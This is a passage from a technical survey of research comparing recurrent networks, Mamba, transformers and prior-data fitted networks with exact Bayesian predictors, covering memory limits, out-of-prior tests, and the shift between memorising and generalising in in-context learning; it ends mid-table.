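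On sequences of 1,024 symbols, LSTMs again did best, while the transformers' performance collapsed soon after symbol 256. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how these transformers encoded position, since their training did not include the codes for later positions. This may not fully explain the collapse, because the transformers in the study of changing coins encoded relative positions, yet the one in the 512-flip example that Genewein and colleagues plotted also predicted poorly after flip 256.

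*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments and suggests that modern sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) show how badly such an approximation can do on a rare task. Suppose a task with a prior probability of one in a million always produces the same sequence, and the sequence's first few dozen symbols also have a probability of about one in a million across all tasks. Suppose a predictor is exactly Bayesian except that, after this opening, it guesses 50–50 for the next 10,000 symbols. Its gap to Bayes is at most about 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. But on this task it loses 10,000 bits over those symbols, while the exact Bayesian predictor loses at most 20 bits over the entire sequence.

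In general, if the gap is $\eta$ bits and a task has prior weight $w$, the extra error on that task can be of order $\eta/w$. Averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, the extra squared error is at most about $0.7\eta$. Under Solomonoff's prior, each additional bit of program length halves a task's weight and so doubles the possible error. Even if the measured gap were tiny, a network might still be unable to predict the output of complex programs, and predicting such output is the main attraction of Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng's results also suggest that giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data would partly remedy this.

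### When the statistic outgrows the memory

If two histories require different predictions but leave a recurrent network in the same state, the network must get at least one prediction wrong. A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ states, so exact prediction is impossible when the sufficient statistic has more than $2^b$ possible values.

The experiments on coins and binary contexts stayed far below this limit. Sequences of up to 20 flips have only 231 possible pairs of counts, which fit in eight bits. A full record of 256 binary symbols takes 256 bits, and the largest LSTM that Grau-Moya and colleagues used has several hundred numbers in its memory. The errors of the weaker recurrent networks therefore probably reflect difficulty in learning to use memory rather than a shortage of it. Mikulik and colleagues similarly found that the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less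 smoothly on their prediction tasks, although three units per layer should be enough in principle.

In a binary Markov chain of order $k$, the next symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols. There are $2^k$ contexts, each with its own unknown probability, and the sufficient statistic includes counts for all of them. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved that if a recurrent network's predictions for these chains stay close to the exact Bayesian predictions on long sequences, the number of bits in its state must grow in proportion to $2^k$, however many layers it has.

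Recording one probability to within 0.01 takes between five and six bits. A chain of order 10 has 1,024 contexts, so it needs more than 5,000 bits. A chain of order 20 needs more than five million. A transformer avoids this particular limit by keeping the whole sequence. The best known construction for transformers has three layers and a width that grows only in proportion to $k$.

How much the limit matters depends on the prior. Bondaschi and colleagues' theorem assumes that every context has its own independent probability. Under the context-tree prior, long contexts are uncommon, so a network with limited memory could still have a small average gap.

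Within the limit, modern recurrent networks can come very close to exact Bayesian prediction. Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023 that some language models use in place of attention, to predict random Markov chains. A single-layer Mamba model closely matched the Bayesian formula for chains of every order they tested. A one-layer transformer failed to match it, and a two-layer transformer matched it less closely than Mamba did.

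They also worked out how the Mamba layer does this. At each step it multiplies its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a term that depends on the latest few symbols. After training, the factor stays close to 1, so the added terms add up to counts of each transition. Determining which count to increase requires at least the last $k+1$ symbols together, and the layer failed when the researchers removed the component that provides them. For chains of order 1, they proved that a simplified layer can reproduce the Bayesian prediction exactly.

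In another experiment, a special symbol preceded each new chain. The factor dropped to 0 at that symbol, which erased the old counts, as the Bayesian predictor requires. This is easier than the problem Genewein and colleagues set, because the network doesn't have to infer when the source has changed.

Looking up arbitrary facts requires more memory. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 keys, each paired at random with one of 1,024 values, and the model must then give the value of one key. The latent task is the table itself, which takes 10,000 bits to store, and no shorter summary is enough to answer every question about it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a lower bound on memory for this kind of task that applies to any model with a fixed-size state, including the full Mamba design. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) applies a similar limit to newer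 designs, including Mamba-3 and Titans, a model whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning as it processes input. Adding layers increases the total state, so a larger model can store a longer table, but for any fixed model some tables are too long to store.

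## Transformers measured against exact Bayesian predictors

Researchers can measure how close a transformer comes to the exact Bayesian answer if they choose the prior themselves and draw new tasks throughout training. Much of this work aims to replace a slow statistical calculation with a single pass through an accurate network.

### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers trained on simulated datasets. Each round of this meta-training draws a task, such as a random function, from the prior and uses it to simulate a dataset. The network receives some of the input–output pairs and only the inputs of the rest, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss on the hidden outputs.

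The number of complete pairs varies, so the network learns to handle datasets of different sizes. By the log-loss identity, whenever its expected loss falls, its predictions get closer to the posterior predictive. The method needs only a program that simulates data from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to draw samples from a posterior, needs a formula for the posterior up to a constant and must be rerun for every dataset.

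Müller and colleagues removed the transformer's positional encodings, so the order of the pairs can't affect the predictions. For numerical outputs, the network assigns a probability to each bin of a histogram.

Their first test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Each value had mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between values at inputs a distance $d$ apart was $\exp(-d^2/0.72)$, so nearby inputs tended to have similar values. Suppose the function equals 1 at $x=0.2$. The value at $x=0.5$ has a correlation of 0.88 with that value, so the exact prediction there has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.47. At $x=0.8$ the mean drops to 0.61 and the standard deviation rises to 0.80. A network has to match this increase in uncertainty as well as the mean.

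In the plotted examples, the PFN's means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With five input variables and up to 2,000 examples, its log loss was also very close to the exact predictor's, and the gap shrank as the number of training datasets increased.

The Bayesian prediction has no exact formula when the smoothness of the function is also unknown. By the same identity, the method with the lowest log loss on simulated data is still the closest to Bayes, although its remaining distance is unknown. The PFN had a lower loss than two common approximations, one that picks a single best smoothness and one that uses MCMC. It was more than 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second, excluding its training, which took up to a few days on one graphics processor.

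### TabPFN and larger datasets

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this method to real tables of data. Nobody knows the right prior for a real table, so TabPFN's accuracy is evidence that its prior is useful, but little evidence of how closely it computes the posterior predictive for that prior. TabPFN-2.5 (2025) and TabPFN-3 (2026) have 18 or 24 layers, compared with 12 in version 2. Kang and colleagues cite reports that the extra layers markedly improved accuracy.

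The first TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving when it was given more. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examines why. For a well-behaved prior, the exact posterior predictive converges, as the dataset grows, to the distribution closest to the truth among those the prior allows. This would explain the improvement if the network stayed close to the posterior predictive on larger datasets. However, training only encourages this for the dataset sizes used in training, and Nagler sees no reason to expect Bayesian behaviour beyond those sizes, whatever the prior.

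Nagler therefore analysed the trained network as an ordinary predictor and split its error into variance, which comes from the particular examples the network happens to receive, and bias, which remains after averaging over possible sets of examples. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the variance vanishes if the effect of changing one example shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but the bias vanishes only if the predictor relies increasingly on examples near the test input.

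For example, suppose the label is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and both kinds are equally common. A predictor that averages all the labels changes by at most $1/n$ when one example changes, so its variance vanishes. But it predicts about 1/2 for every input, however much data it has. Nagler found that the architecture of TabPFN at the time ensured vanishing variance but not this focus on nearby examples, and that a simple correction after training could reduce its bias. TabPFN can therefore improve on large datasets without matching the posterior predictive there. (A later section covers tests of whether its predictions are consistent with one another.)

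*Universal priors* (2026) proposes a more Bayesian explanation for a related problem, in which many hidden quantities share an unknown prior and the network estimates them from noisy data. Its theory assumes that on inputs longer than those in training, the network still updates by Bayes' rule but raises the likelihood to some power. With a power of one half, 30 heads and 10 tails would count as 15 and 5. The study checked the network on its training distribution using mixtures of 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, for which the exact Bayesian estimate is easy to compute. The difference between the transformer's estimate and the exact one was small compared with the exact estimate's own error.

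For Gaussian processes, Kang and colleagues studied how depth limits a network on large datasets. An earlier section described their construction, in which the layers refine the predictive mean and variance step by step. They prove that, for any dataset, its distance from the exact posterior predictive is at most a constant times

$$e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\frac1C+\delta+\varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is the number of bins, $\delta$ is the error in converting the mean and variance to probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the output falls outside all the bins. The number $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the dataset. For a common smooth prior, $\rho$ approaches 1 as the dataset grows, so each layer removes less of the error. In a restricted version of the construction, the error stays below a fixed level if the number of layers grows in proportion to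 the number of examples.

They also trained networks with 4 to 32 layers on datasets of 64 to at most 512 examples, then tested them on up to 1,024. Deeper networks did better on the larger datasets, as did networks trained on a wider range of sizes. Each network's error grew with the size of the dataset. An exact Bayesian predictor has no such error at any size, so these results support the explanation that the networks have too few layers for larger datasets.

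### Posteriors over hidden quantities

The same kind of training can also teach a network to infer the hidden parameters. The loop draws parameters, simulates a dataset from them, and has the network predict the parameters instead of a missing output. By the same argument as for predictions, log loss pushes the network towards the posterior. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) uses this method to estimate the proportions of different foods in a diet. The network outputs a separate 1,000-bin histogram for each proportion. These histograms can have several peaks, but they can't show whether a high value of one proportion goes with a low value of another.

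Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained a transformer to produce samples from the joint posterior over all the parameters. One part of the network reads the dataset. A second part learns a velocity for every point and time, and following these velocities turns random noise into a posterior sample. Training requires only simulated pairs of parameters and datasets, not computed posteriors.

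They tested the method on generalised linear models, factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures, with real and synthetic data. Its samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of MCMC, and better than those from several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is itself an approximation, so this comparison is less exact than the one with Gaussian processes.

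This is direct evidence that a transformer can compute a posterior over latent variables when it is trained to output one, but a network trained only to predict the next item doesn't have that training target.

### Mixtures of regression families

The earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues couldn't distinguish a network that averages over possible noise levels from one that selects a single level, because the two behave alike on long prompts. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, compared transformers with the exact Bayesian average at every prompt length.

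Their functions were linear in ten variables. The first weight was 3 in the first family and −3 in the second, with equal probability, and the other nine weights came from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a prompt has one example, whose first input is 1 and whose other inputs have squares that add up to 9. Given these inputs, the output has a normal distribution with variance 9 and mean 3 in the first family or −3 in the second. If the output is 1.5, the odds are $e^1\approx2.7$ to 1 in favour of the first family, so the posterior mean of the first weight is $0.73\times3-0.27\times3\approx1.4$. A network that selected the more likely family would use 3.

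The 12-layer transformer's errors matched those of the Bayesian average almost exactly. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the weights implied by its predictions, by solving equations from its outputs at 20 test inputs. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian ones at every prompt length, which is much better evidence for averaging than good performance on long prompts. Here, the network doesn't need to identify the family before it solves the problem. But the network was trained on squared error, so the comparison covers only the posterior mean.

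For many other families, including some with sparse weights, the exact Bayesian prediction is impractical to compute, so Panwar and colleagues compared the transformer with MCMC or, where MCMC failed to converge, with strong specialised methods. Transformers trained on mixtures that included decision trees or small neural networks matched transformers trained on one family alone. These comparisons show that the transformers learned the tasks well, but they don't measure how far the predictions were from the exact Bayesian ones.

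They also tested whether transformers prefer simple functions regardless of the prior. The functions were sums of waves with up to ten frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten, the transformer showed no preference for low frequencies, even after only two examples. They then trained another transformer on an equal mixture of ten families, where the first family had only the lowest frequency and each later one added the next, so lower frequencies appeared in more families. This transformer did prefer low frequencies in short prompts. Training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference, so in these experiments the preference came from the prior and not from the architecture.

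### Six sources and their gaps

In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the tokens of a sequence depend on one another, and what follows one token can be evidence about what will follow another. They used six kinds of source:

- Coins have one unknown bias, and separate networks trained on the two-point and uniform priors.
- In the source with a known table, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain.
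- In the source with a hidden table, there are 16 tokens, and the table that links them to pairs changes with every sequence.
- In the source with separate rows, each of 64 tokens has its own row of probabilities for the next token.
- In the source with shared frequencies, one unknown set of overall token frequencies shapes all 64 rows.
- The mixed source uses one of the three 64-token families with a known table, separate rows or shared frequencies, and the network isn't told which.

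A number $L$ controls how uneven the rows are. Each row is the entry-by-entry product of $L$ random probability vectors, rescaled to sum to one. For instance, $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ give roughly $(0.70, 0.28, 0.02)$. With $L=0$ the row is uniform. In the shared-frequency source, the overall frequencies then reshape each row.

The table below gives, in bits per prediction, the largest gap to Bayes that Feder and Urbanke found at any tested point in the sequence. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

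| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known table | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (4 layers) |
| Hidden table | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.025 and 0.022 (8 layers) |
| Separate rows | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (4 layers) |
| Shared frequencies | 0.217 and 0.220 | 0.007 and 0.005 (8 layers) |
| Mixed, first four tokens | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.008 and 0.007 (4 layers) |

Coins were much easier for the two-layer networks, whose predictions differed from the exact ones by only about 0.00001 bits on average. Each network had also learned its own prior. On coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower for the network with the two-point prior than for the one with the uniform prior. The difference between the corresponding exact predictors was 2.290 bits.

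The hidden table shows the effect of size and training most clearly:

| Layers | Training sequences | Gap after 1,024 tokens | Total gap over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 and 0.096 bits | 108 and 105 bits |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 and 0.082 bits | 100 and 99 bits |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.071 and 0.037 bits | 94 and 56 bits |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 and 0.019 bits | 89 and 37 bits |
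| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 and 0.0018 bits | 10 and 8 bits |

The exact predictor loses 27.5 bits over the sequence because it isn't given the table. The maximum is about 28 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible tables. The two-layer networks lost about 100 bits more than the exact predictor, and four times as much training barely helped. The two four-layer runs with the most training ended with gaps to the exact predictor of 0.069 and 0.019 bits, so chance in training can matter as much as size. For one eight-layer network, doubling the training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences cut the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

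The eight-layer networks were also four times as wide as the two-layer ones and had about 26 million parameters instead of half a million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Even the eight-layer networks had gaps of more than 0.02 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times their gaps after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the Bayesian prediction is hardest to imitate in the middle of a sequence. Early on, the data have hardly changed the prior, and late in the sequence nearly all the posterior weight is on one table. In between, a good prediction has to average over many tables.

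### Four tests beyond average loss

Training directly rewards a small average gap on training-like data, so Feder and Urbanke also calculated how the exact Bayesian predictor would respond in four other tests. They kept the networks' weights fixed and gave neither predictor any information about the changes. The first two tests, introduced in an earlier section, scramble the labels of the known-table source or replace its chains partway through.

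| Test | Exact Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss with scrambled labels, $L=1$ | 1.039 bits | 1.040 bits |
| Excess loss with scrambled labels, $L=4$ | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |
| Extra loss from replacing both chains, $L=4$ | 0.355 bits | 0.350 bits |
| Saving when a token first appears, $L=1$ | 0.799 bits | 0.793 bits |
| Saving from token order, $L=3$ | 0.262 bits | 0.263 bits |

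With scrambled labels, let $U$ and $V$ be the two values that the Bayesian predictor reads from the current token, and $U'$ and $V'$ those it reads from the next. On an endless sequence its excess loss approaches

$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits. For $L=4$, the best forecast from two separate chains loses 5.345 bits per token and a forecast from the true source loses 3.108, a difference of 2.237. Both predictors were still slightly above this limit after 1,024 tokens. The agreement was worse earlier on. After 32 tokens the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.209 bits above the exact predictor's, while for the four-layer transformers the difference was about 0.062.

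A predictor that learned the 64 rows separately would eventually have no excess loss on this test, so the test shows that the transformer relied on the pair structure. The test is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular, because any method that finds the best-fitting pair of chains has the same limit.

When the chains change, the losses from the two values add because the Bayesian forecast treats the values as independent. This explains the doubling described earlier, which the transformer reproduced. The transformer's loss also followed the Bayesian curve as both predictors adapted to the new chains.

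The third test measures predictions made just after a token appears for the first time, when there is no record of what follows it. Each transformer used the other tokens only when its prior made them informative. With shared frequencies, other tokens still provide evidence about what is likely to come next. After 64 tokens with $L=1$, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, and the transformer's was lower by almost as much. With separate rows, earlier tokens provide no such evidence, and the exact prediction is uniform. The transformer trained on that source had a loss less than 0.0005 bits above that of a uniform guess, while a simple predictor based on token counts had a loss 0.337 bits above it.

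The fourth test measures when it becomes useful to copy whatever followed the current token last time. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of identical four-layer transformers but shuffled the training sequences for one of each pair. That model could learn token frequencies but not which token follows which. The difference between the two models' losses on ordered test sequences from the shared-frequency source measures the value of token order.

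With $L=0$, every row is the same and order carries no information, so allowing for patterns in it slightly increased the loss of both the transformer and the exact predictor. With $L=3$, using order reduced the loss of each by about 0.26 bits after 64 tokens. The standard errors are nearly 0.03 bits, so the experiment is not precise enough to establish a match as close as the one in the table.

These tests are more demanding than a comparison of average losses because several plausible predictors fail at least one of them. Token counting fails when the rows are separate, and a predictor that ignores the pair structure would respond differently to scrambled labels. But the evidence covers only synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters. Some of the smaller networks had only one training run, and the shared-frequency tests used a single shape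 for the overall frequencies. Matching losses also don't prove that a network computes a posterior.

### Tasks outside the training prior

A network may not match the exact Bayesian predictor on data outside its training prior. Feder and Urbanke tested both coin networks on a coin with bias 0.4. After 256 flips, the network trained on the two-point prior had an excess loss of 0.130 bits, slightly better than the 0.151 bits of the exact predictor with that prior.

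In 256 flips, a coin with bias 0.4 gives about 102 heads, while a coin with bias 0.2 gives about 51, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The network's training data therefore almost certainly contained no sequences with as many as 102 heads. The training data for the network with the uniform prior contained many, and that network's average excess loss was within about 0.00001 bits of the exact value.

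The same contrast appeared when the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. The network with the two-point prior differed from its exact predictor by up to 0.17 bits, while the network with the uniform prior stayed within 0.01 bits of its exact predictor. Scrambled labels are also outside the training prior, but the transformer ended up close to the exact predictor on them, possibly because the two values read from a scrambled token still behave roughly like noisy chains that could have appeared in training.

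Panwar and colleagues found a larger departure with whole families of functions. Each family used ten terms chosen from the 55 squares and pairwise products of ten variables, which allows about 29 billion families. The transformers trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them. An exact Bayesian predictor for the training families gives every other family zero probability, so it should do badly on functions from those other families.

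With 10 training families, the transformer did poorly on unseen families too. As the number of families grew, its error on unseen families fell towards that of the lasso, a regression method that selects a few useful terms from all 55. Its error on the training families rose at the same time, until the two errors were almost equal. By then it behaved much like a transformer trained on the full range of families, which Panwar and colleagues used as a stand-in for the Bayesian predictor with the wider prior. The exact predictor for the training families would have kept its lower error on them.

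## Which prior a network follows when its training tasks are few

Linear regression allows a closer look at the departure from exact Bayesian prediction that Panwar and colleagues found, because researchers can calculate the best predictions both for the training tasks and for new ones.

Suppose an experimenter draws a finite list of tasks from a wide distribution and generates every training sequence from a task on the list. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the listed tasks, and it has the lowest possible expected loss in training. The generalising predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the wide distribution, and it has a higher training loss but the lowest expected loss on newly drawn tasks. Training should therefore favour the memorising predictor however long the list is, yet networks trained on long enough lists behave like the generalising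 predictor.

### A case with two training slopes

Suppose that $y=wx$ plus noise of variance 1, and that the training sequences used only the slopes 0.5 and 2, equally often. The memorising predictor averages these two slopes, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The generalising predictor uses a standard normal prior for the slope, so its estimate is the ridge regression slope, $\sum xy/(\sum x^2+1)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every input be 1 or −1 and every output fall exactly on the true line.

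| Examples seen | Memorising, true slope 2 | Generalising, true slope 2 | Memorising, true slope 1 | Generalising, true slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

If the true slope is 2, the memorising predictor's estimate is close to 2 after four examples, while the generalising predictor still shrinks its estimate towards zero. If the true slope is 1, the memorising predictor starts near the truth only because it averages the two listed slopes. As examples accumulate, its estimate becomes less accurate because it settles on 0.5, the listed slope closer to 1.

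### Regression with a growing list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with both predictors. Each task was a vector $w$ of eight weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each sequence had up to 16 examples, with outputs $y=w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The list contained $M$ tasks, all equally likely, and the transformers minimised squared error. After a set of examples $(x_j,y_j)$, the memorising predictor estimates the weights as

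$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\big)},$$

and the generalising predictor estimates them by ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The memorising estimate converges to the ridge estimate as the list of training tasks grows. A network that resembles ridge regression is therefore surprising only if the list is short enough for the two estimates to differ.

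With up to about 64 training tasks, the error of an eight-layer transformer closely tracked that of the memorising predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew further, the transformer moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. It became far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks.

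Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task without lengthening the list. With shorter lists, this brought the network closer to the memorising predictor. Beyond a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although one would expect extra training to favour the memorising predictor there too. At the threshold, the memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold.

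A shortage of data can't easily explain this. The standard training run used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task even with 32,768 tasks. A four-layer transformer had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, which stayed the same when Raventós and colleagues trained the network four times as long.

To test whether the network remembers the tasks only roughly, the researchers replaced each listed task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred predictor.

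The threshold depends on the network and the problem. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold of the four-layer transformer, while widening the eight-layer one had no effect. For problems with 8, 16 and 32 variables, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. It grew more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible task weights, which increases exponentially with the number of variables.

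Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution and has a higher training loss. The behaviour can still fit another prior, since ridge regression is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, the networks likewise learned the best estimator for that distribution. The results refute the claim that a network always follows the prior of its training tasks, but they are compatible with its predictions following some simple prior.

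Other work suggests that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine the outcome. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved that a single linear attention layer needs only a small number of independent tasks. This may be because such a layer has little room to store a list of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures diversity without counting tasks, and also reports a transition from a specialised solution to a general one.

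### Generalisation that fades during training

Near the threshold, a network can resemble both predictors at different times. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks on much the same regression problem, but with a noise variance of 0.125. The fully trained networks approximated the memorising predictor with up to 128 tasks, fell between the two predictors with 182 or 256, and approximated ridge regression with 362 or more.

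For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again to that of the memorising predictor. Carroll and colleagues call this the transient ridge phenomenon. The same architecture and training tasks can therefore lead to different priors, depending on when training stops.

They explain the detour as a changing trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Their model is a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights, which is separate from the posterior over tasks that a network might compute from a prompt. After $n$ training samples, the log odds of the region of weights that implements ridge regression, against the region that implements the memorising predictor, are approximately

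$$(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{gen}})\log n-(\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})\,n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per sample and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is roughly an effective number of parameters. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

Suppose the memorising predictor is 20 units more complex than ridge regression and its loss is 0.01 lower per sample. The formula then favours ridge regression until about 20,000 samples and the memorising predictor after that. If the loss is only 0.001 lower, the switch comes at about 250,000 samples. A longer list of training tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the switch should come later.

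Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient from how much the loss rose when they disturbed the trained weights. As expected, the coefficient increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the detours began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks only partly implemented the memorising predictor.

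The formula also implies that a network trained on any finite list of tasks must eventually follow the memorising predictor, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never stopped predicting like ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian updating, but they did not determine which from their experiments.

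### Four strategies on Markov chains

In regression, the two predictors use the same evidence and differ only in their priors. With Markov chains, a network can also ignore some of the evidence. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. They described the networks' behaviour with four strategies:

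| Evidence used | With the training chains | With the current sequence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of symbols | Average the training chains, favouring those whose long-run frequencies fit the counts | Predict each symbol at its frequency so far |
| Counts of transitions | The memorising predictor | The generalising predictor |

The symbol-counting strategies discard the order of the symbols, but Bayesian prediction for these chains depends on that order. A network that follows one of these strategies is therefore not Bayesian for these chains under either prior.

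Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies, and the fits were almost perfect. When trained on 64 chains, the network at first predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared so far in the sequence, then switched to the generalising predictor. After about 1,000 training steps, it began shifting slowly towards the memorising predictor. The researchers fitted the averaging weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the same weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and then decline.

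Making the network four times as wide meant that the generalising predictor needed 16 times as many chains to appear, or 1,024. Chains with two states instead of ten are much easier to store, and when the network trained on these, the generalising predictor almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Both results fit the idea that networks memorise when memorising is easy.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a network can solve either from stored knowledge or from the prompt. Its networks ended up with a strategy that combines the two, and the strategies shared some internal circuitry, so learning one could help another develop.

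### Memorisation that gives way to generalisation

The reverse order also occurs in grokking, where a network first fits its training data without generalising and then, after much more training, suddenly generalises. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied this with tasks of the form $z=ax+by \pmod p$. The pair $(a,b)$ is the latent task, and the network has to infer it from examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$.

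Six-layer transformers were trained on 32 to 512 tasks, with other tasks and some inputs held back for testing. Accuracy on new tasks with familiar inputs became high at 256 training tasks. Accuracy on new tasks with new inputs appeared only with the largest sets of training tasks, and depended on the share of inputs used in training.

Qchohi and Rossi approximated a posterior over the network's weights and measured how much the predictions differed between weights sampled from it. This disagreement fell sharply when the network began to generalise, so it could reveal the change without labelled test data. But it measures uncertainty about the weights given the training data. Even with no such uncertainty, the network's predictions could still reflect uncertainty about which task produced a prompt. The result therefore helps to identify when the transition happens but doesn't show which prior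 over tasks the network follows afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues' trade-off also doesn't account for grokking. It describes moves from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones, whereas they describe grokking as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss. They note that their framework can cover such moves only through smaller terms that the formula above leaves out.

### A posterior over strategies

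*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to predict these transitions. It uses rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under limited resources. In this account, training updates a posterior over two strategies, the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor, and the network's output is the average of their predictions, weighted by that posterior.

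After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L\;-\;\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss. $K$ is a predictor's complexity, measured as the compressed size of its code and data, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows with the list of tasks. The exponent $\alpha$ makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, $\beta$ controls the penalty for complexity, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence.

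Early in training the penalty dominates and favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The evidence for memorising grows with every step and eventually outweighs the penalty, unless $\Delta L$ is practically zero. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty or halving the loss advantage would quadruple the time until the network switches to memorising. A longer list of training tasks raises the penalty and shrinks the loss advantage, so the time should grow faster than the number of tasks.

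Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three problems: linear regression, drawing coloured balls from an urn with unknown proportions, and labelling a noisy item. The network could label the item from stored knowledge of the training items or by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt. For each of 72 combinations of architecture and problem version, they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to checkpoints from 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They also tested the formula under conditions they had left out of the fit.

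| Problem | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation with its position between the two predictors |
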